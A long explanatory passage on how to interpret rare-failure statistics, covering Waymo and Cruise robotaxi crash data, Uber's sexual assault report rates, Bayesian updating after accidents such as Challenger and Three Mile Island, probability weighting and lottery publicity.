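The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. An empty car can't have an injured passenger, so it has an advantage in injury counts. Waymo's injury crash rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49, and some of that gap must come from empty seats. The rate is still 72% lower if you include seven further crashes with injuries of unknown severity. The ideal figure for somebody deciding whether to ride would be passenger injuries per mile with a passenger on board, but the study does not give it.

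### Waymo's figures to June 2026

On September 24, 2026, Waymo announced figures that cover more than five times the mileage in the IIHS study. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. The company estimated that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also estimated 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. The airbag figure helps with the problem of empty cars, since a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anybody is inside.

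The 82% reduction is very close to IIHS's 81%, but Waymo's crash rates are more than twice IIHS's, at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. One reason is that Waymo counts any alleged injury, including minor ones that the IIHS researchers thought a person would not have reported. To keep the comparison fair, Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

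Waymo also weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. This probably matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and its own cars' rate at 0.67, a reduction of 90%. IIHS's human rate for the wider San Francisco area is 1.27. Raising that by Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes gives about 1.9, which shrinks Waymo's reduction to about 64%. Weighting by location is reasonable, because a driver in the centre faces more risk than one in a suburb, but the size of the San Francisco reduction depends heavily on it, and the percentage alone doesn't show this.

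Two crashes in Austin had left it unclear how Waymo compared with human drivers there. The new figures also show that after 21 million miles in the city, Waymo's injury crash rate was 84% lower than theirs.

### Why deaths need far more miles

The driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS study had no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence that they are safer than human drivers. Human drivers in those cities were in fatal crashes at a rate of about 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles of driving would put about 1.1 vehicles in fatal crashes. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of finishing the study without a fatal crash.

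Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they are safe. Their simplest case is a fleet that never fails. If *R* is the chance of driving one mile without a failure and *C* is the level of confidence you want, the number of miles is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

The exact form of the 3/*n* rule can be rearranged to find *n*, which is the number of miles in this example. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the fleet would need only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show the same for injuries.

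A self-driving fleet that has some fatal crashes needs far more test miles than one that has none. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, you would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. Showing the same for injuries would take 161 million miles.

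*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind, including Kalra and Paddock's, rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, because that calculation doesn't use the normal distribution. It doesn't matter much for the 11 billion either, because you would expect about 99 deaths over that distance. It matters if the cars are much safer than human drivers. For cars that are 80% safer, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles, which can't be right, because even a fleet that never kills anybody needs 275 million.

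When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo has now driven about 271 million, almost the distance in their simplest case, but that case assumes no deaths, and there have been two publicly known fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* reports that on January 19, 2025, a Tesla going about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a 27-year-old man died. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that on September 14, a motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian, and another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove off.

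Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death through June 2026, two in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, so one more of them may have been fatal. Waymo leaves out crashes for which it couldn't get the police report. The count may also have risen since June. On November 16, 2026, a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix, and The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* lists one person with life-threatening injuries.

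At the human rate from the IIHS study, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. The actual count of two is a third of that, but chance alone would produce two or fewer about 6% of the time. The 95% interval for the robotaxi rate runs from 96% below the human rate to about 20% above it. The comparison is rough because the years and the mix of cities differ, but it is consistent with Waymo's statement that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. There is good evidence that robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes, but no proof yet that they save lives.

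### One every eight minutes, or one in 15,700 trips

The same choices arise with harms that people do to each other through a platform. In August 2025, the *New York Times* article *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025) revealed that 400,181 Uber trips in the United States between 2017 and 2022 had led to reports of sexual assault or sexual misconduct, about one every eight minutes. Dingell (2026), a member of Congress, repeated the figure in a letter to the company.

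Uber replied on the day the article appeared. In *Uber's record on safety is clear*, Nilles (2025) wrote that there had been 6.3 billion trips in those six years, so 0.006% of them led to reports. That is about one trip in 15,700. The article's statement and Uber's are both correct and describe the same reports.

The eight-minute figure doesn't account for the number of trips. Americans took about 2,000 Uber trips a minute, or roughly 16,000 for each report. If Uber had doubled in size and each trip had been just as safe, there would have been a report every four minutes. But the figure does reflect how many people were affected, which matters when deciding how much effort Uber should put into prevention.

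The figure per trip doesn't show how the risk adds up over many trips. Somebody who takes 500 trips has about a 3% chance that at least one leads to a report, assuming the risk is the same on every trip. In practice the risk varies. Uber's own analysts found that attacks happen mostly late at night and at weekends, often after a pickup near a bar, and that most victims are women. A man going to work in the morning is probably much safer than the average suggests, and a drunk woman going home at two in the morning is in more danger. Drivers file reports too, so the rate doesn't measure only the risk to passengers.

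Both figures include everything from unwelcome remarks to rape. Nilles told the *Times* that about 75% of the reports were "less serious", such as flirting or comments on somebody's appearance. Uber had previously disclosed 12,522 reports of serious sexual assault for the same years, or about one in 500,000 trips. It puts the rate for the most serious reports at one in 5 million trips.

Uber's categories of misconduct also need careful interpretation. If 75% of the 400,181 reports were less serious, about 100,000 were more serious, eight times the number Uber published. Its safety reports cover only five of the 21 categories it tracks, and leave out masturbation and threats of sexual violence. Nilles says that Uber chose those five because they are the least subjective, and that it never audited most of the reports, some of which may be mistakes or attempts to get a refund.

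False reports would make the true rate lower, but unreported assaults would make it higher. Steel found that Uber employees thought incidents were probably under-reported, because victims feel ashamed or afraid and many drivers know where their passengers live. If, hypothetically, only one incident in five were reported, the rate would be about one in 3,100 trips. Calculating the rate more precisely from the reports would not reduce this uncertainty.

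The count and the rate can also move in opposite directions. Uber says its rate of serious sexual assault reports fell by 44% between 2017 and 2022, while Steel writes that the number of these reports rose as ridership grew, especially after the pandemic. No central database records sexual violence across the industry, according to a government report that Steel cites, so passengers can't use Uber's figures to judge whether an ordinary taxi would be safer.

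## Work out how far one failure should move you

A headline about an accident usually reports one failure. How much that failure should change your estimate of the failure rate depends on how much you already knew and how many uses went well over the same period. A failure in a product's first week can justify a much larger change than the same failure after ten years of use.

Bayesian updating is the standard method for combining what you already believed with new evidence. You start with a prior, which is your belief about the failure rate before the news. For each rate you consider possible, you work out how probable the new evidence would be if that rate were true. You then shift your belief towards the rates that make the evidence more probable. A crash therefore raises your estimate of the crash rate, and a million trips without a crash lower it.

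### Adding the failure to a record

The simplest way to write down a prior is as a record of *a* failures in *b* uses. If you then learn of *k* failures in *n* more uses,

estimated failure rate = (*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *n*).

This assumes that failures happen independently at a constant rate *r*, so the probability of *k* failures in *n* uses is proportional to *r*^*k* × e^(−*nr*). It also assumes that your prior belief in each rate follows a gamma distribution, a curve proportional to *r*^(*a*−1) × e^(−*br*) with an average of *a*/*b*. Multiplying the two gives the same kind of curve, with *a* + *k* in place of *a* and *b* + *n* in place of *b*.

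Suppose a new product has had one failure in a million uses and a mature product has had 100 in 100 million. Both have an estimated failure rate of one per million. The table shows how each estimate changes after another 100,000 uses.

| Estimated failures per million uses | New product | Mature product |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After one failure in 100,000 further uses | 1.82 | 1.01 |
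| After no failures in 100,000 further uses | 0.91 | 0.999 |

One failure nearly doubles the estimate for the new product but raises the estimate for the other by about 1%. For a product with a record as long as Waymo's, one more crash of a common kind should hardly change the estimate.

The bottom row is easy to forget because people rarely report periods without a failure. For the new product, you would expect a failure in about one of every ten periods of 100,000 uses. An 82% rise one time in ten roughly cancels a 9% fall the other nine times, so the estimate should stay about the same on average. If you revise it only after failures, it will drift upward. After ten failures in ten million further uses, the estimate should still be one per million (11 failures in 11 million uses). If you add the failures but leave out the uses, you get 11 per million.

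The count of new uses should start from when you last settled on an estimate. If you start it the day before the accident, any product will look dangerous.

### When a product is either sound or faulty

Sometimes you have to judge whether a product works as its maker says or has a serious flaw. Suppose you see a 90% chance that it fails once in a million uses and a 10% chance that it fails once in 10,000. Then you hear of one failure.

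The probability of exactly one failure in *n* uses is about *nr* × e^(−*nr*). After 10,000 uses, that is about 1% for the sound product and 37% for the flawed one, so the failure is 37 times as probable if the product is flawed. Your odds of a flaw were 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 37 gives about 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

After a million uses, the flawed product should have failed about 100 times. The chance that it failed only once is about 4 in 10^42, so you can almost entirely rule out the flaw.

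| Uses in which the one failure happened | Belief that the product is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 80% |
| 46,500 | 10% (no change) |
| 100,000 | 0.06% |
| 1 million | practically zero |

"Product fails" could be the headline in every row, but a reader needs to know the number of uses to tell whether the news is bad or good. In the second row, the average failure rate you expect rises from 11 per million to 81 per million, while in the last row it falls to one per million.

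The answer also depends on the prior. If you had given the flaw a 1% chance instead of 10%, one failure in 10,000 uses would raise that chance to only 27%. A probability like 4 in 10^42 is too small to take literally, because the calculation leaves out other explanations. For example, the company might be hiding most of its failures, and even a one in a thousand chance of that matters far more than the calculated figure.

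### How much an official estimate is worth

Companies and agencies often supply the prior as an official failure rate. If that rate comes from a long record of use, *b* is large and one failure should change your estimate little. A rate that comes from a calculation may deserve much less weight.

Suppose a product's official failure rate is 1 in 100,000 uses, and it fails once in its first 1,000 uses. If you treat the official rate as equal to a record of 10 failures in a million uses, your estimate rises by about 10%. If you treat it as equal to only 0.1 failures in 10,000 uses, which is the same rate based on much less evidence, your estimate rises tenfold.

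Research on expert judgement gives reasons to choose the smaller weight for a rate that nobody has tested. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reviewed experiments in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. Between 20% and 50% of the right answers fell outside those ranges. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the true height, and none did.

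Experts also overlook ways for things to go wrong. Slovic and colleagues showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked what share of failures each accounted for. Some people saw a version with three of the six main causes missing. The share they gave to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly. A failure that was missing from the official list is therefore evidence that the list is incomplete, and it justifies a larger change in your estimate of the risk than a failure the experts had allowed for.

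### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. It was the 25th shuttle flight. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

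One loss in 25 flights is almost 800 times as probable at the engineers' rate as at the managers' official rate. If you had given the managers a 99% chance of being right and the engineers 1%, that one loss should have raised the engineers' chance to about 89%.

The 24 successful shuttle flights before the Challenger loss were very weak evidence for the managers' low estimate of the risk. Even if the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, NASA would have had a 79% chance of completing all 24 without a loss.

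There was also reason to doubt the official figure before the accident. NASA's range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, and 121 of them, about 1 in 25, had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

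Earlier shuttle flights had also had near misses, in which hot gas eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. On one flight the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody understood what was happening. Someone who counts only lost shuttles would record each of those flights as a success.

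The updating formula assumes a constant rate, so it fits the shuttle's main engines poorly. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but 13 of those failures came in the first half. Engineers had since fixed many of the causes, so counting all 16 would overstate the risk. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise, which works out to 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that engineers had not solved. He also warned that some of the fixes might have missed the true cause.

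NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about one every 68 missions. That is much closer to the engineers' figure, even though NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger.

### Three Mile Island and signal value

An accident can be strong evidence even if it hurts no one. In 1979 a cooling malfunction at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of a reactor's core and destroyed the reactor. According to *Three Mile Island Accident*, a page from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, no one was injured, and the escaped gas gave local residents no radiation dose above background levels.

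*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) used the accident to explain signal value, which is how much an accident reveals about the chance of further accidents, apart from the harm it did. A small reactor accident may cause much wider alarm than a train crash that kills many people, because people think they understand railways but take the reactor accident as a warning of worse ones.

This explains the size of the public reaction but does not show that the reaction was right. An accident can seem like a warning yet reveal very little. To judge its real signal value, you need to know how uncertain the failure rate was beforehand and whether investigators found a cause that could recur elsewhere. The uncertainty was large for reactors. In 1975, the US government's Reactor Safety Study calculated the chance of a core melt, but Slovic and colleagues quote a review committee that was "certain" the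 study's error bands were understated.

Nuclear engineers argued about how to update their risk estimates after Three Mile Island. Apostolakis and Mosleh had used Bayes' theorem in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence* (1979) to combine expert opinion about core melts with operating experience, including near misses. When a critic said they had misapplied the method, they replied that it would be inappropriate to treat Three Mile Island as just another statistical point. They thought new evidence about such rare events would almost always come as expert opinion.

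They had a good reason, since the accident only adds one to *k* in the formula, whatever engineers learn from taking the reactor apart. But if experts must judge the strength of the evidence, two of them can follow the same rules and reach different answers. Apostolakis and Mosleh accepted this in a later reply, and asked how their critics would derive an objective measure of what the accident showed.

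Whether to count Three Mile Island as a failure depended on the definition of a core melt. *Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability* (Lewis, 1984), published five years after the accident, took as evidence that there had been "no core melt yet", which cut the average estimate by a factor of two to four. *Core-Melt Probability Update* (Lewis, 1988) defined a core melt as "core on the floor", so a partly melted core inside the reactor did not count. If your prior is worth one failure, counting Three Mile Island as a second doubles your estimate compared with leaving it out.

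### When a failure reveals conduct

An accident can also change your opinion of the organisation that runs the technology. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people wrongly see disasters such as Challenger and Three Mile Island as freak accidents, when organisations had known about the hazards and failed to act. But all their cases are disasters, so they can't show how often organisations ignore similar warnings and nothing happens.

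On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then moved on, dragging her underneath. Most of the evidence about Cruise's conduct came from what the company did afterward.

Cruise (2024) filed two investigations of the accident with a state regulator. In one, the engineering firm Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting the woman, but that an alert driver would not have kept driving afterward. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate a collision could detect only her raised leg, and the software classified a frontal collision as a side one. The car therefore started to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane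 in the wrong place. It stopped because one of its wheels was turning out of step with the others, not because the software had detected a person underneath.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) said that all 950 units with the software had the defect, and that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even once every 10 million miles is only about 7% of the injury crash rate that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers in Waymo's cities, though most of those injuries were probably less severe. If Cruise's estimate was right, a software update would remove a small part of the total risk. But by then regulators had reason to doubt what Cruise told them.

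The California DMV said it suspended Cruise's driverless service because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the order, the video Cruise showed officials the day after the accident ended at the car's first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting.

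Cruise's staff remembered it differently. The other investigation, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, found that they meant to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but that internet problems probably interfered in three meetings. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings, but none of those who briefed the DMV pointed it out. The firm did not interview the regulators and could not establish which video the DMV saw.

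SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) reported the firm's conclusion in its headline, while Fortune (2024) quoted the firm's criticism of a "passive, nontransparent approach". The conclusion looks weaker now because, in November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge over a report to NHTSA that left out the dragging. The company agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors deferred the case (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

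Concealment should change an estimate more than the hidden failure alone would, because it casts doubt on every other number from the same source. Suppose a company has reported 10 failures in 10 million miles, and then promptly reports another. If the extra miles are negligible, the rate rises by 10%. If an outsider discovers the eleventh failure instead, and you conclude that the company reports only half of its failures, the 10 it reported suggest a total of about 20, so your estimate doubles.

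A company that hides something gives you reason to doubt it, but much less reason to doubt its competitors. Waymo continued to operate driverless cars in California after Cruise lost its permits, NBC Bay Area reported. If regulators had reacted only to the image of a driverless car dragging a pedestrian, they might have stopped both companies.

### Whether limited thinking time excuses the bias

In the cases so far, a large reaction was right because the failure was strong evidence. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) offer a different defence in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*. They argue that thinking about extreme outcomes more often than they happen can be a sensible use of limited time, even when it makes people overestimate how common those outcomes are.

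The theory assumes that people decide by imagining a few possible outcomes. If they imagined outcomes only as often as they really occur, they would miss rare disasters. For example, riding a motorcycle without a helmet has a one in a million chance of catastrophe. You would need to imagine almost 700,000 rides to have even a 50% chance of thinking of the catastrophe once. If the catastrophe is a billion times as bad as an ordinary ride is good, the expected harm is 1,000 times the benefit of riding, but you would almost always ride.

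Lieder and colleagues show that it is more efficient to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how extreme it is. In this example, the catastrophe then comes to mind first more than 99.8% of the time, and imagining one outcome is enough to make the right decision. People can in principle correct for the distortion by giving extreme outcomes less weight when they add up what they imagined, but here that only works once they have also imagined some ordinary rides, which would take about 1,000 attempts. Anyone who stops after two or three attempts makes a good decision but greatly overestimates the risk.

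To test the theory, the researchers asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. The rest tended to overestimate extreme events more, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events. Their estimates for murder were roughly 160 times too high, while those for headaches were about right. But murder is also far rarer than headaches, and people tend to overestimate rare events whether they are extreme or not. Better evidence comes from gambling experiments by Madan and colleagues, which the researchers reanalysed. In those experiments, an extreme and a moderate result came up equally often, and most people recalled the extreme one first.

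The argument is a good reason not to call every overestimate foolish, but it assumes people start from roughly the right probabilities. Suppose a ride is worth 1 to you, an accident is worth -100,000, and the chance of an accident is one in a million. The expected loss from an accident is then 0.1, so the ride is worth taking. According to the theory, the accident should come to mind about 9% of the time, and most of what you imagine will favour riding. But if you hear of failures 500,000 times as readily as successes, as in the earlier example of selective reporting, and your memory reflects what you hear, the accident comes to mind more than 99.99% of the time and you refuse the ride. Limited thinking time can justify giving extra attention to terrible outcomes, but that extra attention doesn't correct for selective reporting.

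The defence is also weaker when people have more time. Lieder and colleagues say that it makes sense to calculate when people have the numbers and the stakes are high enough. They also say that nobody has measured how much time or effort it takes to imagine one more outcome, so their results show only that the bias could be rational in principle. A pedestrian who sees a robotaxi pulling away has a second or two to decide whether to step back and should think of the worst case first, but a legislator who spends months on a robotaxi bill has time to look up the failure rate.

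## Check the weight you give a small probability, with lotteries as the comparison

The Texas lottery commission gives a "Winning Ticket Sold Here" sign to each shop that sells a winning jackpot ticket, but there are no signs for losing tickets. Lotto Texas, the game with the largest jackpots, had 68 winning tickets between January 2000 and June 2002. The sales figures in *Lucky Stores, Gambling, and Addiction* (Guryan and Kearney, 2005) imply roughly two billion losing ones.

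News about a technology that rarely fails is selective in the same way as lottery publicity, but it features the bad outcomes. It discourages people from getting into the car, whereas lottery publicity encourages them to buy a ticket. The earlier formula for selective reporting also applies to lotteries if you replace failures with wins. Few people would call a photograph of a grinning winner a good reason to buy a ticket. By the same standard, a photograph of a crash is not enough reason to refuse a ride, though you may have other reasons.

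Selective publicity can't fully explain lottery sales, because many players know the published odds and still buy tickets. Their estimate of the chance may be accurate, so an explanation also has to account for how much weight they give that chance when they choose.

### How much a small chance counts

Probability weighting is the tendency to give a stated small probability more weight in a choice than its size warrants. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured it with 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. Each student chose repeatedly between a gamble with stated odds and various sure amounts of money, until the researchers could tell which sure amount the student valued as much as the gamble.

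In a study by Tversky and Kahneman, the median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, although it pays only $5 on average. A 5% chance of losing $100 seemed as bad as a sure loss of $8. The students would therefore overpay both to get a small chance of winning and to avoid a small chance of losing. Tversky and Kahneman think this helps explain why lotteries and insurance are both popular.

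They described the pattern with a weighting function, which converts a stated probability *p* into the weight it gets in a choice:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The further γ falls below 1, the more the formula overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. The students' median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 0.1% chance of a loss, *p*^γ is 0.0085 and the denominator is about 1.01, so the weight is roughly 0.8%.

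| Stated chance | Weight if it is a chance of a gain | Weight if it is a chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 13% | 11% |
| 50% | 42% | 45% |
| 99% | 91% | 95% |

The students received a flat fee, so their choices didn't affect their pay. But Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at those stakes, the Beijing students valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its average payoff.

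The lowest probability that the Berkeley and Stanford students saw was 1%, and the formula fits well only between about 5% and 95%. The 0.1% row is therefore an extrapolation, and extrapolating much further gives absurd answers. For example, the formula and the researchers' estimate of how people value large sums together imply that the median student would value a one in 25 million chance of $10 million at about $74. A Lotto Texas ticket cost $1, and it's hard to imagine many people paying $74 for one.

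Serious accidents with a well-tested technology often have probabilities in this untested range. The formula gives a one in a million chance of a loss a weight of about one in 14,000, but nobody should take that figure literally. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them. Two people who agree on the same tiny accident rate may therefore react in opposite ways, with one refusing to ride and the other ignoring the risk.

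### Too high an estimate or too much weight

Someone who believes that a 0.1% risk is 1% overestimates it. If they then choose as if that 1% were 4%, they also overweight it. The two errors multiply, so they treat the risk as 40 times larger than it is. Learning the correct figure would remove the overestimate, but by the formula they would still treat the risk as 0.8%.

The availability heuristic concerns the estimate. A published failure rate may correct that estimate without changing what a frightened person does.

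A refusal alone doesn't show that somebody overweights the risk. A fatal accident is far worse than a taxi ride is good, so even a tiny chance of one can reasonably outweigh a small saving in time or money. People also dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size. The median student accepted an even chance of losing $50 only if the other side of the bet paid about $101.

You can examine the weight separately by keeping the outcome the same and changing only its probability. For example, you might compare what you would pay to cut the chance of a particular accident from 2% to 1% with what you would pay to cut it from 1% to zero. Both cuts lower the chance of the same accident by one percentage point, so the two amounts should be about equal if you use the probabilities as stated. Under the weighting function, the cut to zero is worth about 75% more.

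You can repeat the exercise with two in a million, one in a million and zero. If only the last step, to zero, seems worth paying for, you want certainty, which no form of transport can give you. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because being able to stop worrying has some value, but you would be paying mostly for peace of mind and very little for preventing injuries.

### Shops that sold a winning ticket

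In *Gambling at Lucky Stores*, Guryan and Kearney (2008) measured how ticket buyers react when a shop sells a winner. Busy shops are more likely to sell one, so comparing winning shops with all others would mislead. As their earlier working paper explains, they instead compared shops that had sold the same number of tickets in the week of the win, because chance alone decides which of those shops sells the winning ticket. As a check, they compared the same shops' sales in the preceding weeks and found no reliable difference.

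| Game | Jackpots | Winning tickets | Rise in the shop's sales of that game a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotto Texas | $1.03 million to $51 million | 68 | 38% |
| Texas Two Step | $200,000 to $1.6 million | 55 | 22% |
| Cash Five | $8,888 to $93,201 | 571 | 12% |

For Lotto Texas, sales rose by about 276 tickets per winning shop. Part of the increase lasted up to 40 weeks, even though a ticket from one of these shops was no more likely to win than one from anywhere else.

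The response was stronger in poorer areas and in areas where more adults had not finished high school. For Lotto Texas, the estimates imply that sales would rise 9% in an area where every adult had finished high school and double in an area where 90% had not. These figures are for whole areas, so they don't show which residents bought the extra tickets.

Guryan and Kearney think customers came to believe the winning shop was lucky. The main rival explanation is advertising. A win gets people talking, which could remind them to play or make playing more fun, even if they understand the odds perfectly.

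Other shops within a mile had no reliable increase, though general publicity should have helped them too. The researchers telephoned shops that had sold a Lotto Texas winner, and none reported any change in advertising except the new sign. All the shops had already displayed lottery advertisements, so the sign can't have worked by telling customers that the lottery existed. It probably worked because customers thought the shop's win mattered. But nobody asked the customers what they believed, and some may just have enjoyed buying a ticket at a shop that had sold a winner.

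The effect on the winning shop is also not a clear case of the availability heuristic. If a local win made winning easier to imagine and so seem more likely, people should have bought more tickets at all the shops nearby. In a follow-up paper, *Is Lottery Gambling Addictive?*, Guryan and Kearney (2009) report that Lotto Texas sales at the other shops in the winner's postal area rose by about 5%. They suggest that general advertising may have caused this, or that residents thought their own chances had improved after seeing somebody local win. Only the second explanation resembles availability, and it would account for a 5% rise at most. The comparison of shops within a mile did not detect that rise.

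The follow-up paper also found that about half of the initial increase across the postal area remained after six months. By then some people may have been playing out of habit. Similarly, people who switch to another way of getting to work after a robotaxi accident could keep using it long after they have stopped worrying.

Players sometimes expect a winner not to repeat. Guryan and Kearney describe studies of numbers games in Maryland and New Jersey, where people bet on a number of their choice. After a number came up, the money bet on it fell sharply and took several months to recover. Players apparently thought the number had become less likely to win again, while in Texas they seem to have thought the shop was more likely to sell another winning ticket. After a crash, people can likewise convince themselves either that another is coming or that another is unlikely.

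### People who read the odds and people who learn them

The students who overweighted small probabilities had read them on a screen. People who learn the odds by trying something repeatedly often choose as if they gave rare events too little weight. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 students at the Technion in Israel. In one problem, the students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, with each point worth two cents. Half read this description. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see its outcomes before making one choice that counted.

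Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the sure loss and so avoided the rare large one, compared with 28% of those who pressed the buttons. Twelve of the 25 students who pressed the buttons had seen the large loss less often than expected from its probability. All twelve chose the gamble, as did six of the other thirteen. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

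Small samples explain much of this. The median student pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare event less often than expected from its probability. A small sample is more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% event, about 392 will see the event fewer than the expected two times, and about 323 will see it more than twice.

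Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. They found a smaller gap of 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and about 7.5 when both were risky. Deciding whether to take a robotaxi or stay at home is closer to the first case. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver has two risky options, so the gap may matter less for them.

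When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in about a third of trials. But the gap remained when people had seen the rare event about as often as the stated odds implied, so small samples are not the only cause. Researchers disagree about whether people also give too little weight to the rare events they do see. Of the analyses Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 pointed to underweighting and 14 to overweighting.

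Hertwig and colleagues use a childhood vaccine to illustrate how the gap might cause disagreements. Parents who look up the vaccine read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. A doctor knows the same figure but also remembers many vaccinations that went well. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen a seizure. The parents may give the figure too much weight and the doctor too little, though the researchers did not test this.

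Regular users of a technology are in the same position as the doctor. If one robotaxi ride in a million ends in a serious accident, someone who takes a robotaxi to work and back for ten years, or about 5,200 rides, has a 99.5% chance of never being in one. If the cars are ten times as dangerous, the chance is still 95%, so the commuter will probably feel safe in either case.

People who know the cars only from headlines may be too afraid, but the experiments explain their fear less well. The students in the description group read exact odds, whereas a headline usually gives none. Readers of headlines have to guess how common accidents are, and they may overestimate the risk before they give it any weight. In the experiments, an event also counted as rare if its probability was 20% or less, and the rarest in the 2004 study had a probability of 2.5%. The results don't show that a one in a million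 accident would produce a gap of the same size.

### Floods that people forget and disasters that never happened

A dramatic event can make people more cautious for a while, even if the danger has barely changed. Gallagher (2014) studied this in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, using records of floods and flood insurance across the United States. The number of insurance policies in flooded communities rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then gradually returned to its earlier level over roughly nine years. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, the rise was about a third as large.

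The mistake may lie in the decline in insurance rather than in an overreaction to the flood. If too few people had insurance before the flood, they came closer to a sensible decision after it, then lost that improvement as they forgot. Gallagher concluded that the pattern best fits people who learn from floods but forget the older ones or never knew about them. For instance, a family that moved to town five years after a flood may not know that their street was under water.

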